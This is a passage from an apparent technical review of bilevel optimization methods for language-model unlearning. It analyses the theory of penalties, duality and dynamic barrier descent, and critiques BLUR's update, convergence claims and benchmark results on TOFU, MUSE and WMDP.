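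For α = 2, which covers θ², the guarantee is only approximate. The true solution comes within ε of minimizing the weighted sum if λ ≥ ρl²/(4ε). This bound is tight in the example, where θ + λθ² has a minimum of −1/(4λ) and equals 0 at the true solution.

Their assumption also limits how far the upper-level loss F can fall below its correct value F*. If the lower-level loss exceeds m by ε, then F is at least F* − l(ρε)^(1/α). When ρ and l are 1, this bound guarantees that F falls no more than 0.001 below F* if ε is at most 10⁻³ for α = 1, 10⁻⁶ for α = 2, or 10⁻¹² for θ⁴, where α = 4.

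When g is smooth, as neural network losses usually are, its gradient is zero at the solution, so the balance equation reduces to ∇F = 0. A finite multiplier therefore exists only if the solution is a stationary point of F. If F is convex, such a point minimizes F even without the constraint.

In the general form, En-Naciri and colleagues replace Slater's condition with partial calmness, which requires that loosening the value-function constraint by a small amount u improve the upper-level loss by at most a fixed multiple of u. The condition makes a weighted sum exact, but the θ² example violates it because loosening the constraint by u improves the upper-level loss by √u.

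### Super-optimal points

At θ = −0.05 the upper-level loss in the example is −0.05, lower than at the solution. Such points have a loss below F* because they violate the constraint slightly, and Giang-Tran and colleagues call them super-optimal. If forgetting is the lower-level problem, a super-optimal model has a lower retain loss than any model that fully minimizes the forget loss, because it forgets slightly less.

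Algorithms for these problems typically guarantee that the lower-level loss converges to m and that the upper-level loss ends up no higher than F*. In the θ² example this is enough to force θ to 0. But Giang-Tran and colleagues give a convex problem where it isn't, with two variables x₁ ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1:

F = x₂² − 2x₂ + max(0, 100 − x₁)² and g = x₂²/x₁

The lower level is minimized when x₂ = 0, so F* is 0, reached wherever x₁ is at least 100. If x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ grows, the lower-level loss 1/x₁ converges to its minimum of 0, but F stays at −1 once x₁ passes 100. An algorithm following this path would make steady progress on the lower level and have a stable upper-level loss, but that loss would be 1 below F*.

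The weighted sum fails here too. For any λ, taking x₂ = 1 and x₁ large enough brings F + λg as close to −1 as desired. In the θ² example, a larger weight brought the answer closer to the correct one, but here the answer is wrong even in the limit as the weight grows.

Giang-Tran and colleagues prove that, for convex problems, this difference determines whether the usual algorithmic guarantee forces the upper-level loss to converge to F*. The guarantee does so if and only if strong duality holds, meaning that the lowest value of F + λ(g − m) converges to F* as λ goes to infinity. Strong duality holds in the θ² example, where that lowest value is −1/(4λ), and fails in their example, where it stays at −1. It is sufficient because, for any small error e, some λ gives F + λ(g − m) ≥ F* − e at every point. As g approaches m, the term λ(g − m) vanishes, so F can't remain more than e below F*.

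Strong duality is much weaker than exactness of the weighted sum because it doesn't need a finite multiplier. It holds if points with nearly minimal g must lie close to argmin g. Even then, points whose losses approach the optimal values may not approach a solution. For example, with a third variable x₃, let g = x₃² and F = x₂²/x₁. If x₁ grows while x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, both losses approach their optimal values, but the point stays at distance 1 from the nearest solution.

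This failure also cannot occur when the set of bilevel solutions is bounded. Giang-Tran and colleagues show that this boundedness is equivalent to Levitin-Polyak well-posedness, which means that any sequence whose losses converge to F* and m has a subsequence that converges to a solution. Restricting the weights to a bounded region ensures this condition. Without that restriction, the condition can easily fail for neural networks, even apart from their lack of convexity. For example, in the two-weight network from the previous section, u can grow without limit while v shrinks and the output uv stays the same.

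These results concern the limit and give no rate of convergence. The θ² example is well-posed in this sense, yet a tolerance of one millionth still moves its solution by one thousandth.

### What gradient methods can guarantee

*Functionally Constrained Algorithm Solves Convex Simple Bilevel Problems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that no first-order method of the usual kind can guarantee, for all convex problems, that it will nearly minimize g and also bring the upper-level loss within a given distance of F*, above or below. The result covers methods that use only gradients and can change a number in θ only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it. These include ordinary gradient descent and most published methods for simple bilevel problems.

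Like Li's result in the previous section, this one holds for any number of steps and a solution within distance 1 of the start. Even with smooth losses, the upper-level loss can start at least 1/48 away from F* and stay unchanged for the entire run.

This can happen with the kind of chain that the previous section described. Take 1,000 numbers that all start at zero, with the lower-level loss

g = ⅛ (θ₁² + (θ₁ − θ₂)² + … + (θ₉₉₉ − θ₁₀₀₀)² + θ₁₀₀₀²) − ¼ R θ₁, with R = √0.003

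The minimizer's 1,000 entries decrease linearly from about 0.055 to almost 0. The upper-level loss F is half the sum of squares of the last 500 entries, so it is about 0.063 at the minimizer and 0 at the starting point. F stays at 0 for the first 500 steps because those entries are all still 0.

The starting point is super-optimal, meaning that its upper-level loss is below the bilevel optimum, and its lower-level loss is within 0.0004 of the minimum. Longer chains make the lower-level loss even flatter, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every chain length.

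Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute guarantees, which put F within ε of F*, from weak ones, which only keep F from exceeding F* by more than ε. For smooth losses, a weak guarantee requires on the order of 1/√ε steps, as many as minimizing a single smooth convex loss. Their method matches this up to a logarithmic factor. It first estimates m, then guesses a value t for F* and minimizes the larger of F − t and g minus the estimate of m. If the result is near or below zero, t is achievable and the method lowers t; otherwise it raises t.

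They tested it on a regression problem with Wikipedia data, looking for the smallest coefficients among those that fit best. The target accuracy was one millionth for both losses. The output's upper-level loss was more than one millionth below F*, which satisfies the weak guarantee but violates the absolute one.

An absolute guarantee becomes possible again if g rises at a known rate with distance from its minimizers, as Chen, Shi and colleagues assume. Nobody knows such a rate for a language model, so a low retain loss is poor evidence that the developer has found the bilevel solution, since the model may be super-optimal.

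### Stationary points for nonconvex losses

When the losses are not convex, algorithms aim for approximate stationarity. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, define an (ε_F, ε_g)-stationary point as a θ for which some λ ≥ 0 gives

‖∇g(θ)‖² ≤ ε_g and ‖∇F(θ) + λ∇g(θ)‖² ≤ ε_F

The first inequality means that g is nearly flat at θ. The second means that, apart from a small remainder, ∇F is either zero or points in the opposite direction to ∇g. Any small step that lowers F noticeably must then raise g. The definition sets no upper limit on λ, which matters because λ may have to be very large.

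In the θ² example with ε_g = 0.0001, every θ from −0.005 up to but not including 0 satisfies both conditions, with λ = 1/(2|θ|). The solution θ = 0 does not, for any ε_F below 1, because ∇F + λ∇g equals 1 there. An algorithm that meets Cao and colleagues' definition in this example therefore has to stop just short of the solution. They state that the definition is equivalent to the absence of noticeably better points nearby, but this equivalence fails where ∇g is exactly zero.

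*To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* uses a stricter lower-level condition, which also accounts for curvature, to avoid saddle points of g.

### Dynamic barrier gradient descent

Gong, Liu and Liu introduced dynamic barrier gradient descent in 2021. Each step replaces θ with θ − ηd, where the direction d stays as close as possible to the upper-level gradient while still reducing the lower-level loss:

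minimize ‖d − ∇F‖² over d, subject to ∇g · d ≥ φ

For small η, the step lowers g by about η(∇g · d), so the constraint requires a decrease of at least ηφ. Cao and colleagues set φ = β‖∇g‖² for some β > 0, so the required decrease is larger where g is steeper.

If ∇F already satisfies the constraint, then d = ∇F. Otherwise the closest allowed direction adds just enough of ∇g to meet the constraint with equality. Substituting d = ∇F + λ∇g into ∇g · d = β‖∇g‖² and solving for λ gives β − (∇F · ∇g)/‖∇g‖². Both cases together are

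d = ∇F + λ∇g, where λ = max{β − (∇F · ∇g)/‖∇g‖², 0}

The method is a weighted sum whose weight changes at every step. Each step requires one gradient of each loss and two inner products, so the method is practical for large models. *BLUR*'s projected update and the earlier method BLOOP belong to the same family. BLOOP removes the entire component of ∇F along ∇g, even when that component would have helped reduce the lower-level loss.

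In the θ² example with θ negative, λ is β + 1/(2|θ|). With β = 1, λ is 11 at θ = −0.05 and 1,001 at θ = −0.0005. The direction d is still 2βθ, because the large multiplier offsets the small gradient. Each step therefore multiplies θ by 1 − 2ηβ, which brings θ smoothly to 0. With a fixed weight λ, θ would have stopped at −1/(2λ).

The multiplier generally grows for the same reason. Near a stationary point of g, if ∇F still has a component of size c pointing against ∇g, then λ is β + c/‖∇g‖, which goes to infinity as ∇g goes to zero. In their original analysis, Gong and colleagues assumed a bounded multiplier for their main rate and studied the algorithm only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

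Cao and colleagues obtain the first guarantee at both levels with steps of ordinary size. They bound λ‖∇g‖², the form in which λ enters their estimate of progress, rather than λ itself. If ‖∇F‖ is at most G, this product is at most β‖∇g‖² + G‖∇g‖, which goes to zero as ∇g does. With ε_F = ε_g = ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps. Because ε bounds a squared gradient norm, reducing both norms to 0.01 requires ε = 0.0001 and about 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants. The guarantee also applies only to the best point the method visits, which may not be the last.

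They compared the dynamic method with fixed weights on a problem whose lower-level minimizers form the curve x₂ = sin(10x₁). The upper-level loss was the squared distance to the point (−π/20, −1). The dynamic method kept reducing both measures of stationarity, ∇g and the part of ∇F perpendicular to ∇g. With fixed weights, larger values of λ reduced ∇g faster at first, but progress then stalled. Only small values of λ reduced the perpendicular part of ∇F.

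However, the target point lies on the curve, so the two goals are compatible and every positive weight gives the same global solution. The experiment therefore compares how well the algorithms move toward that solution, but doesn't test the error that a fixed weight introduces when the goals conflict.

### Noisy gradients

Fine-tuning estimates gradients from small random batches, and a large multiplier amplifies the errors in those estimates. In the example, ∇g is −0.001 at θ = −0.0005. If noise adds +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, the measured gradient is +0.009 or −0.011. With β = 1, +0.009 gives λ = 0 and d = 1, while −0.011 gives d = −0.011. The average direction is about 0.49 instead of the correct −0.001, so θ drifts away from the solution.

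*Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* stabilizes the multiplier by adding a small number γ to the denominator:

λ = max{β − (∇F · ∇g)/(‖∇g‖² + γ), 0}

This method, SDBPG, trades some accuracy for stability. With exact gradients and the values from the paper's experiment, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.0001, the θ² example settles at about −0.04. A weighted sum with λ of about 13 gives the same answer. In theory γ and β shrink as the run gets longer, which removes this error in the limit.

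The perturbation alone does not give a usable bound on the number of samples. The proof also sets λ to zero whenever the measured ∇g is small and points against ∇F. It assumes that the iterates rarely enter the region where the exact gradients meet both conditions. In the θ² example, that region lies just to the left of zero, where the good approximate solutions are. The assumption is easier to justify when the goals don't conflict. The paper's example of a problem that satisfies it has ∇F perpendicular to ∇g wherever ∇g is small.

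A second version, PR-SDBPG, removes the assumption. It replaces the constraint on d with a penalty for violating it, which keeps the multiplier below a fixed bound however small ∇g becomes. A third version, VR-PR-SDBPG, also reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce noise, and needs a slightly stronger smoothness condition. To reach an (ε, ε)-stationary point, they need the following numbers of samples, up to constants:

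| Method | Upper-level samples | Lower-level samples | Rare visits assumed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDBPG, best case | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ | Yes |
| PR-SDBPG | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε¹⁰ | No |
| VR-PR-SDBPG | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ | No |

For ε = 0.01, the lower-level count is 10¹² in the best case for SDBPG and 10²⁰ for PR-SDBPG. These worst-case bounds far exceed any fine-tuning budget.

The experiment applied all three methods to unlearning, with forgetting as the lower-level objective. On TOFU, a 1.2-billion-parameter model had to forget 200 question-and-answer pairs and keep 3,800. Each of these methods took 1,500 steps and used four examples from each set per step, or 12,000 examples in total. The comparison method took 60 steps and used all 200 forget examples and a fixed set of 400 retain examples at each step. On news data from MUSE, a seven-billion-parameter model had 100 questions to forget and 100 to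 keep.

The three methods reduced the gradient measures faster than the comparison method, per example and per second. SDBPG was fastest, followed by VR-PR-SDBPG and PR-SDBPG. But the theorem for SDBPG does not explain this result, because it requires batches of 1,500 retain examples and 2.25 million forget examples for a run of 1,500 steps.

The measurements also don't show how much the models forgot. They track the average size of ∇g and d, and ∇g can be small even if a model has forgotten nothing. The forget loss was negative preference optimization (NPO), which falls towards zero as the model's probability for the unwanted answers falls relative to the original model's. Unlike the sign-flipped text loss, it has a lower bound, but it never reaches zero because a model with finite weights gives every answer some positive probability. If training can push the loss arbitrarily close to zero,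 argmin g is empty, and the bilevel problem that these methods approximate has no solution.

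## BLUR: forgetting first, usefulness second

Reisizadeh and colleagues based their unlearning method, BLUR (bi-level unlearning), on the simple bilevel problem, with the forget loss f at the lower level and the retain loss r at the upper level. They released it in 2025 and published it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. BLUR did better than most earlier methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. But the bilevel problem has no solution with the forget loss BLUR uses most often, and lowering that loss can take a model well past the point where it resembles one that never saw the data.

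*BLUR* justifies putting forgetting first by citing privacy law and the need to remove bias from models. It acknowledges that a developer could swap the levels, but rejects this as a poor choice conceptually and numerically, without giving results. *BLADE* (2026) uses the swapped order.

### Conflicting gradients

The BLUR paper's main evidence against a fixed weight is a training run on MUSE's news articles. The paper applied NPO to LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with a weight of 1 on the retain loss. At each step it measured the cosine similarity between ∇f and ∇r, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was negative for most of the run, and other weights between 0.5 and 2 gave the same pattern.

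They also checked which loss each combined step would reduce. Some steps favoured the forget loss and others the retain loss, with no consistent priority, because when the two gradients conflict, the combined step favours the loss with the larger gradient. For example, if ∇f has length 1, ∇r has length 2 and their cosine similarity is −0.8, the inner product of ∇f with ∇f + ∇r is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so a small descent step along the combined gradient raises the forget loss.

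These measurements are weaker evidence against the weighted sum than they seem. At any minimum of f + λr, the gradients satisfy ∇f = −λ∇r, so their cosine similarity is −1 unless both are zero. Nonzero gradients therefore point in opposite directions even when a weighted-sum run reaches its minimum. Near that minimum the combined gradient is also small, so batch noise can determine which loss a step favours. The measurements show that a fixed weight doesn't protect forgetting at every step, but not that the final model is worse.

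### The update

BLUR replaces θ with θ − ηu at each step, where

u = γ∇f + ∇r − [(∇f · ∇r)/‖∇f‖²] ∇f

The last term removes the component of ∇r along ∇f. The remainder is perpendicular to ∇f, so a small step along it barely changes the forget loss. The positive number γ sets the speed of forgetting, because ∇f · u always equals γ‖∇f‖².

Suppose ∇f = (1, 2), ∇r = (2, −6) and γ = 1. The inner product ∇f · ∇r is −10 and ‖∇f‖² is 5, so the component of ∇r along ∇f is −2 × (1, 2) = (−2, −4). Subtracting it from ∇r leaves (4, −2), and adding ∇f gives u = (5, 0). With η = 0.01, this step lowers the forget loss by about 0.05 and the retain loss by about 0.10. The plain sum ∇f + ∇r = (3, −4) would lower the retain loss by 0.30 but raise the forget loss by 0.05.

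Like BLOOP, BLUR removes the component even when it would help. If ∇r is (2, 6) instead, both losses fall in similar directions, and the plain sum (3, 8) lowers the forget loss by 0.19 and the retain loss by 0.54. BLUR's direction is (0.2, 2.4), which lowers them by only 0.05 and about 0.15. Dynamic barrier descent, from the previous section, avoids this problem by keeping the multiplier on the lower-level gradient at zero or above. BLUR allows a negative multiplier, which here is −1.8.

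### Which forget losses have a minimizer

BLUR accepts any forget loss and any retain loss. In the experiments, the retain loss is the ordinary text loss, except with RMU, described below. In the forget losses below, p is the probability that the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. Each loss is for one example, and training averages it over the forget set.

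Gradient ascent minimizes log p, the text loss with its sign flipped, which has no lower bound and so no minimizer. Its gradient also doesn't shrink as forgetting proceeds. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that in a simple classifier, an example the model has already forgotten still contributes a gradient of constant size. On TOFU this causes what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's utility soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish. GradDiff adds the retain loss to gradient ascent, which slows the damage but doesn't give the forget loss a minimum.

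Zhang and colleagues proposed NPO to fix this. Its loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number. The loss cannot go below 0, and its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). This factor is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as p falls. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at about 13.9. It falls to 1.9 when p is ten billion times smaller than p₀, and the factor is then 0.18. As β approaches 0, the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent.

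As the previous section noted, the NPO loss never reaches its lower bound of 0, because finite weights keep p above zero. But it can get as close to 0 as desired. A language model turns its output scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. At weights where each forget answer contains at least one token that isn't among the model's top choices, multiplying the last layer's weights by a growing number k sends p to 0 for every answer. For example, with two possible tokens and a score gap of 2 against the answer's token, that token's probability is 0.12. With k = 5, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.000045. The loss therefore has no minimizer, so BLUR's upper level has no lower-level solutions to choose from.

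SimNPO, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops the comparison with the original model. They argue that this comparison makes NPO spend effort on examples that are already nearly forgotten, while neglecting those the model memorized strongly. For an answer with n tokens, their loss equals

(2/β) log(1 + e^α p^(β/n))

where α ≥ 0 is a margin that makes the loss demand more forgetting. Dividing by n stops long answers from looking forgotten merely because the probability of any long text is low. This loss also approaches 0 only as p does, so it has no minimizer for the same reason as NPO.

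RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which replaced CUT in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Let h(θ) be the activation that a forget text produces at a chosen layer, and let v be a fixed random vector of length 1. The forget loss is

‖h(θ) − cv‖²

with c = 6.5 in BLUR's experiments. The retain loss is the squared distance between the current and original activations on retain texts. The forget loss reaches 0 if some finite weights turn every forget text into the activation cv. A large network may have enough freedom to do this for a finite forget set, and then many weights would probably do it equally well, leaving the upper level a real choice. If the network can only get closer to cv as its weights grow, the minimizer may again fail to exist.

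Even when a minimizer exists, strict priority can make a model trained with RMU much less useful. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the first word doesn't depend on the rest. If a biology paper and a Wikipedia article both begin with "The", the forget loss pulls that activation towards cv and the retain loss pulls it back to its original value. If cv is attainable, the solution to the bilevel problem moves the activation all the way there, however much this harms ordinary text.

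Restricting the weights to a closed and bounded region gives all four losses a minimizer, since they are continuous, but the solution then depends on the size of the region. Suppose the forget loss is e^(−θ) and the retain loss is (θ − 1)². If θ must lie between −10 and 10, the only minimizer of the forget loss is θ = 10, so the retain loss, which is 81 there, doesn't affect the solution. Widening the limits to ±100 moves the solution to θ = 100 and raises the retain loss to 9,801. A tolerance on the forget loss works better here. Minimizing the retain loss while requiring only that e^(−θ) be at most 0.01 gives θ ≈ 4.6 and a retain loss of about 13, for any limits on θ that allow that value.

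BLUR's experiments impose no such limits, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the weights move. Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO therefore leaves far more time to stop before the model collapses, but the weights keep moving under both methods.

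### The convergence theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a theorem about the sizes of ∇f and u. They assume that both losses have smoothly varying gradients and that a single constant bounds the size of both losses and both gradients at all weights. The second assumption fails for the usual retain loss, which is the ordinary text loss, because that loss has no upper bound unless something confines the weights.

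Under these assumptions, the average of ‖∇f‖² over a run of T steps falls in proportion to 1/√T, and the average of ‖u‖² in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, reducing the average of ‖u‖² to 0.01 takes about 10⁸ steps, compared with about 10⁴ in Cao and colleagues' analysis of dynamic barrier descent. *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* also notes that BLUR's theorem requires exact gradients, whereas fine-tuning estimates them from batches.

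The theorem doesn't establish Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that ∇f and u both go to zero as training continues. Its rates require a step size chosen in advance for a run of T steps, so a larger T describes a different run. Within any one run, a small average guarantees only that the values are small at some step, which may not be the last. If the step size stays fixed as T grows, the bound stops falling at a positive value.

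The conditions that define success have a more basic problem. In the 2025 version, Reisizadeh and colleagues look for a θ and a multiplier ζ with

∇r + ζ∇f = 0 and ∇f = 0

For smooth losses, these conditions can hold together only where ∇r = 0, as explained in the previous section, so they exclude any solution at which more forgetting would still reduce usefulness. The published version instead requires the squared lengths of ∇f and ∇r + ζ∇f to be within small tolerances. This is Cao and colleagues' definition from the previous section, except that ζ may be negative.

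The relaxed conditions can hold when the goals conflict, but only with a large multiplier. BLUR's multiplier is

ζ = γ − (∇f · ∇r)/‖∇f‖²

ζ then diverges as ∇f vanishes, like the multiplier in dynamic barrier descent. If ‖∇r‖ stays at 1 while ‖∇f‖ falls to 0.001, a small u requires a ζ with a magnitude of about 1,000. The published version states that BLUR satisfies both conditions in the limit but does not mention the divergence.

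### Checking the one-dimensional example

As the first section showed, the example by Reisizadeh and colleagues, with retain loss (θ − 2)² and forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, distinguishes the bilevel problem from the weighted sum less than they intended. Both have the solution θ = 1 whenever the weight λ on the forget loss is at least 1. The published version of their paper still repeats the preprint's claim that every value from −1 to 1 becomes optimal as λ goes to infinity.

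A smooth forget loss would have demonstrated their point. Let f be the squared distance from θ to the interval between −1 and 1. Every point in that interval still minimizes f, and the bilevel solution is still θ = 1. But the minimum of the weighted sum is now at θ = 1 + 1/(1 + λ), which is 1.1 for λ = 9 and 1.01 for λ = 99, and never exactly 1.

This version also reveals a weakness in BLUR itself. With a single weight, ∇r lies entirely along ∇f, so BLUR removes all of it and the update is u = γ∇f. Starting from θ = −3 with γ = 1 and η = 0.1, BLUR moves to −2.6, then −2.28, and converges to −1, where the retain loss is 9, compared with 1 at the solution. Both ∇f and u go to zero, so the run meets the published success conditions to any accuracy, with a multiplier that goes to minus infinity. Dynamic barrier descent keeps ∇r here because moving right reduces both losses. With β = 1 and the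 same step size, it crosses the interval and converges to 1.

A language model has billions of weights, and BLUR removes only one direction from the retain gradient at each step, so the loss is much less severe. It also matters only when the gradients agree, which was uncommon in the measurements on NPO. Still, the example shows that small values of ∇f and u don't guarantee that BLUR has found the most useful model among those that forget equally well. Requiring ζ ≥ 0, as Cao and colleagues do, would rule out this false solution.

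### Results on TOFU

The TOFU experiments used a LLaMA model with about one billion parameters. BLUR and NPO had the same forget loss, β and learning rate, so comparing them mostly tests the update. "BLUR–NPO" in the table means BLUR with the NPO loss.

| Method | Forget quality, 10 authors | Utility, 10 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.60 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.60 |
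| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0.00 | 1 × 10⁻²³⁹ | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0.52 | 4 × 10⁻²¹⁹ | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| BLUR–NPO | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

BLUR had the best forget quality on both tasks and kept more utility than NPO, although SimNPO kept the most. The improvement in forget quality is hard to interpret because forget quality is a p-value. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, and NPO passes that threshold on both tasks. A rise from 0.08 to 0.91 means there is less evidence of a difference from the retrained model, but it doesn't measure how much smaller the difference is.

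### Results on MUSE

Lee and colleagues measure verbatim memorization in MUSE by giving the model the start of a passage and scoring how closely its continuation matches the real one. For knowledge memorization they score its answers to questions about the text in a similar way. The results on the news articles were:

| Method | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retain set |
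| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.3 | 107.9 | 22.9 |
| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 109.5 | 41.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 109.4 | 37.5 |
| SimNPO | 6.7 | 46.2 | 62.6 | 35.9 |
| BLUR–NPO | 0.0 | 29.0 | 109.5 | 46.7 |

BLUR reduced knowledge of the forget set by 19% and raised knowledge of the retain set by 12% compared with NGDiff, an earlier method that rescales the two gradients. During training, BLUR first drove verbatim memorization to zero and then gradually regained knowledge of the retain set, as expected from a method that puts forgetting first. On the Harry Potter books, it also kept the most retain knowledge of any unlearning method, scoring 52.7 against 49.3 for SimNPO, but the retrained model scored 74.5.

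Part of BLUR's gain over NPO on the news articles came from tuning. Reisizadeh and colleagues tuned BLUR's settings but took those of the other methods from earlier papers. Their best BLUR run used 2.5 times NPO's learning rate and half its β. At NPO's learning rate and β, with γ = 1, BLUR scored 37.9 on forget-set knowledge and 40.5 on retain-set knowledge, compared with 43.9 and 37.5 for NPO. BLUR still does better on both measures, but by less than in the main table.

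The best result was also sensitive to γ, which appears nowhere in the bilevel problem. With the other settings fixed, the scores were:

| γ | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 32.9 | 27.1 |
| 0.9 | 34.2 | 30.3 |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| 1.1 | 46.7 | 43.6 |
| 1.2 | 22.1 | 40.1 |

Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.9 reduced retain-set knowledge by 16 points, and raising it to 1.1 restored 18 points of forget-set knowledge. Such small changes in the algorithm should have made little difference if training had come close to a well-defined solution. The irregular pattern suggests that chance variation between runs is also large. At NPO's learning rate and β, the scores varied by only about four points over the same range of γ.

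Most of the memorized text came back after further training. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on 600 samples from the forget set. BLUR was more resistant than NPO, with its verbatim score rising from 0.0 to 48.4 while NPO's rose from 0.0 to 56.6. The original model scored 58.4. Both unlearned models kept a score of 41.6 on retain-set knowledge.

### Results on WMDP

The WMDP experiments used Zephyr-7B. Guessing would give 25% on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions.

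| Method | MMLU | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 58.1 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| NPO | 40.0 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| SimNPO | 47.1 | 41.6 | 32.2 |
| BLUR–NPO | 48.4 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| RMU | 57.1 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| NGDiff–RMU | 57.4 | 35.6 | 26.8 |
| BLUR–RMU | 57.0 | 26.9 | 26.6 |

BLUR–RMU gave the strongest result in the paper. It reduced accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to nearly the level of guessing and lowered the MMLU score by about one point. BLUR–NPO removed almost as much hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU by nearly ten points. The choice of losses therefore affected usefulness more than the choice between BLUR and a weighted sum. RMU is the only one of these forget losses for which BLUR's lower level could have a solution, though the experiment doesn't show that training found it.

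The settings for BLUR–RMU indicate that the developer still has to balance the goals by hand. RMU multiplies the retain loss by 1,200 and uses a learning rate of 0.00005, while BLUR–RMU uses γ = 0.00125 and a learning rate of 0.04. Under the update rules as written, both methods move the model's weights along ∇f at a rate of 0.00005. The rate for the retain gradient is 0.04 in BLUR–RMU and 0.06 in RMU. Apart from the projection, the two methods therefore weight the two losses similarly. Reisizadeh and colleagues had to search for γ between 0.001 and 0.002, even though rescaling the forget loss does not change the solution to the bilevel problem.

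### Forgetting more than the retrained model

On the news articles, BLUR's verbatim memorization is 0.0, while the retrained model's is 20.8. The retrained model never saw these articles, but it can still guess part of how a sentence continues because news uses common phrases and predictable facts. BLUR suppresses even these guesses. Pushing the score below 20.8 moves the model away from one that never learned the text, though it looks like better forgetting if the goal is to minimize the score.

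To measure privacy leakage, Lee and colleagues run a membership inference attack on forget-set passages and on similar passages the model never saw. They score the attack by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and close to 0 or 1 when the attack separates the two groups almost perfectly. Leakage is the percentage difference between this AUC and the retrained model's, and they accept values between −5 and 5.

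The retrained model's AUC on the news articles is 0.47, so a leakage of 109.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.47 × 2.095 = 0.98, and the original model's leakage of −99.8 corresponds to about 0.001. Before unlearning, the attack could recognize the articles by their unusually low loss. After BLUR, it could recognize them almost as reliably by their unusually high loss. If someone asked a developer to delete their data, an attacker could still tell that the model had once contained it.

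NPO and NGDiff leak just as much, so the leakage probably comes more from the forget loss and how far training lowers it than from BLUR's update. Gradient ascent has a leakage of only 5.2, but it scores zero on retain-set knowledge. On the Harry Potter books, BLUR's leakage is −22.6, which Lee and colleagues would count as too little forgetting, even though the model scores zero on both memorization measures. Training with one forget loss can therefore overshoot the retrained model on some measures and undershoot it on others.

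On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, the original model has a forget quality of 8 × 10⁻²², and gradient ascent lowers it to 10⁻²³⁹. By this measure, gradient ascent makes the model easier to distinguish from the retrained model than it was before unlearning.

The bilevel problem, as stated, requires this overshoot, because the retrained model doesn't minimize the forget loss. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the original model gives each one probability 0.9 while the retrained model gives each one 0.2. With β = 0.1, the NPO loss is 13.9 for the original model and 7.7 for the retrained one. Training can reduce it much further, towards 0. So even if limits on the weights gave NPO a minimizer, the retrained model would normally not be among the points available to the upper level.

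Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that minimizing the forget loss is the wrong goal. They varied the weight on the retain loss while using NPO to make a model forget 20 TOFU authors. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles one that never learned the data. Forget quality fell only at larger weights. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would.

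This weakens the argument from privacy law. A duty to delete data justifies requiring forgetting, but only to the retrained model's level, and going further can create a new leak. A constraint that keeps the forget loss near that level would match the duty better than argmin f, although a developer can't know the level exactly without retraining. The case for BLUR is stronger for hazardous knowledge, because developers want the knowledge gone and have no retrained model to imitate. BLUR–RMU came close to the accuracy of random guessing with little loss on MMLU.

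## OFMU: stationary points in place of minimizers

*OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) ranks the two goals as BLUR does, with forgetting at the lower level and usefulness at the upper. It requires only that the gradient of the forgetting objective be zero, not that the model be optimal for forgetting. A model that has forgotten nothing can meet that requirement, and in a simple case such a model is the only solution.

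### The penalized objective and its two loops

Write ℓ(θ) for the ordinary text loss on the forget set and r(θ) for the retain loss. OFMU's lower level maximizes

Φ(θ) = ℓ(θ) − β cos(∇ℓ, ∇r)

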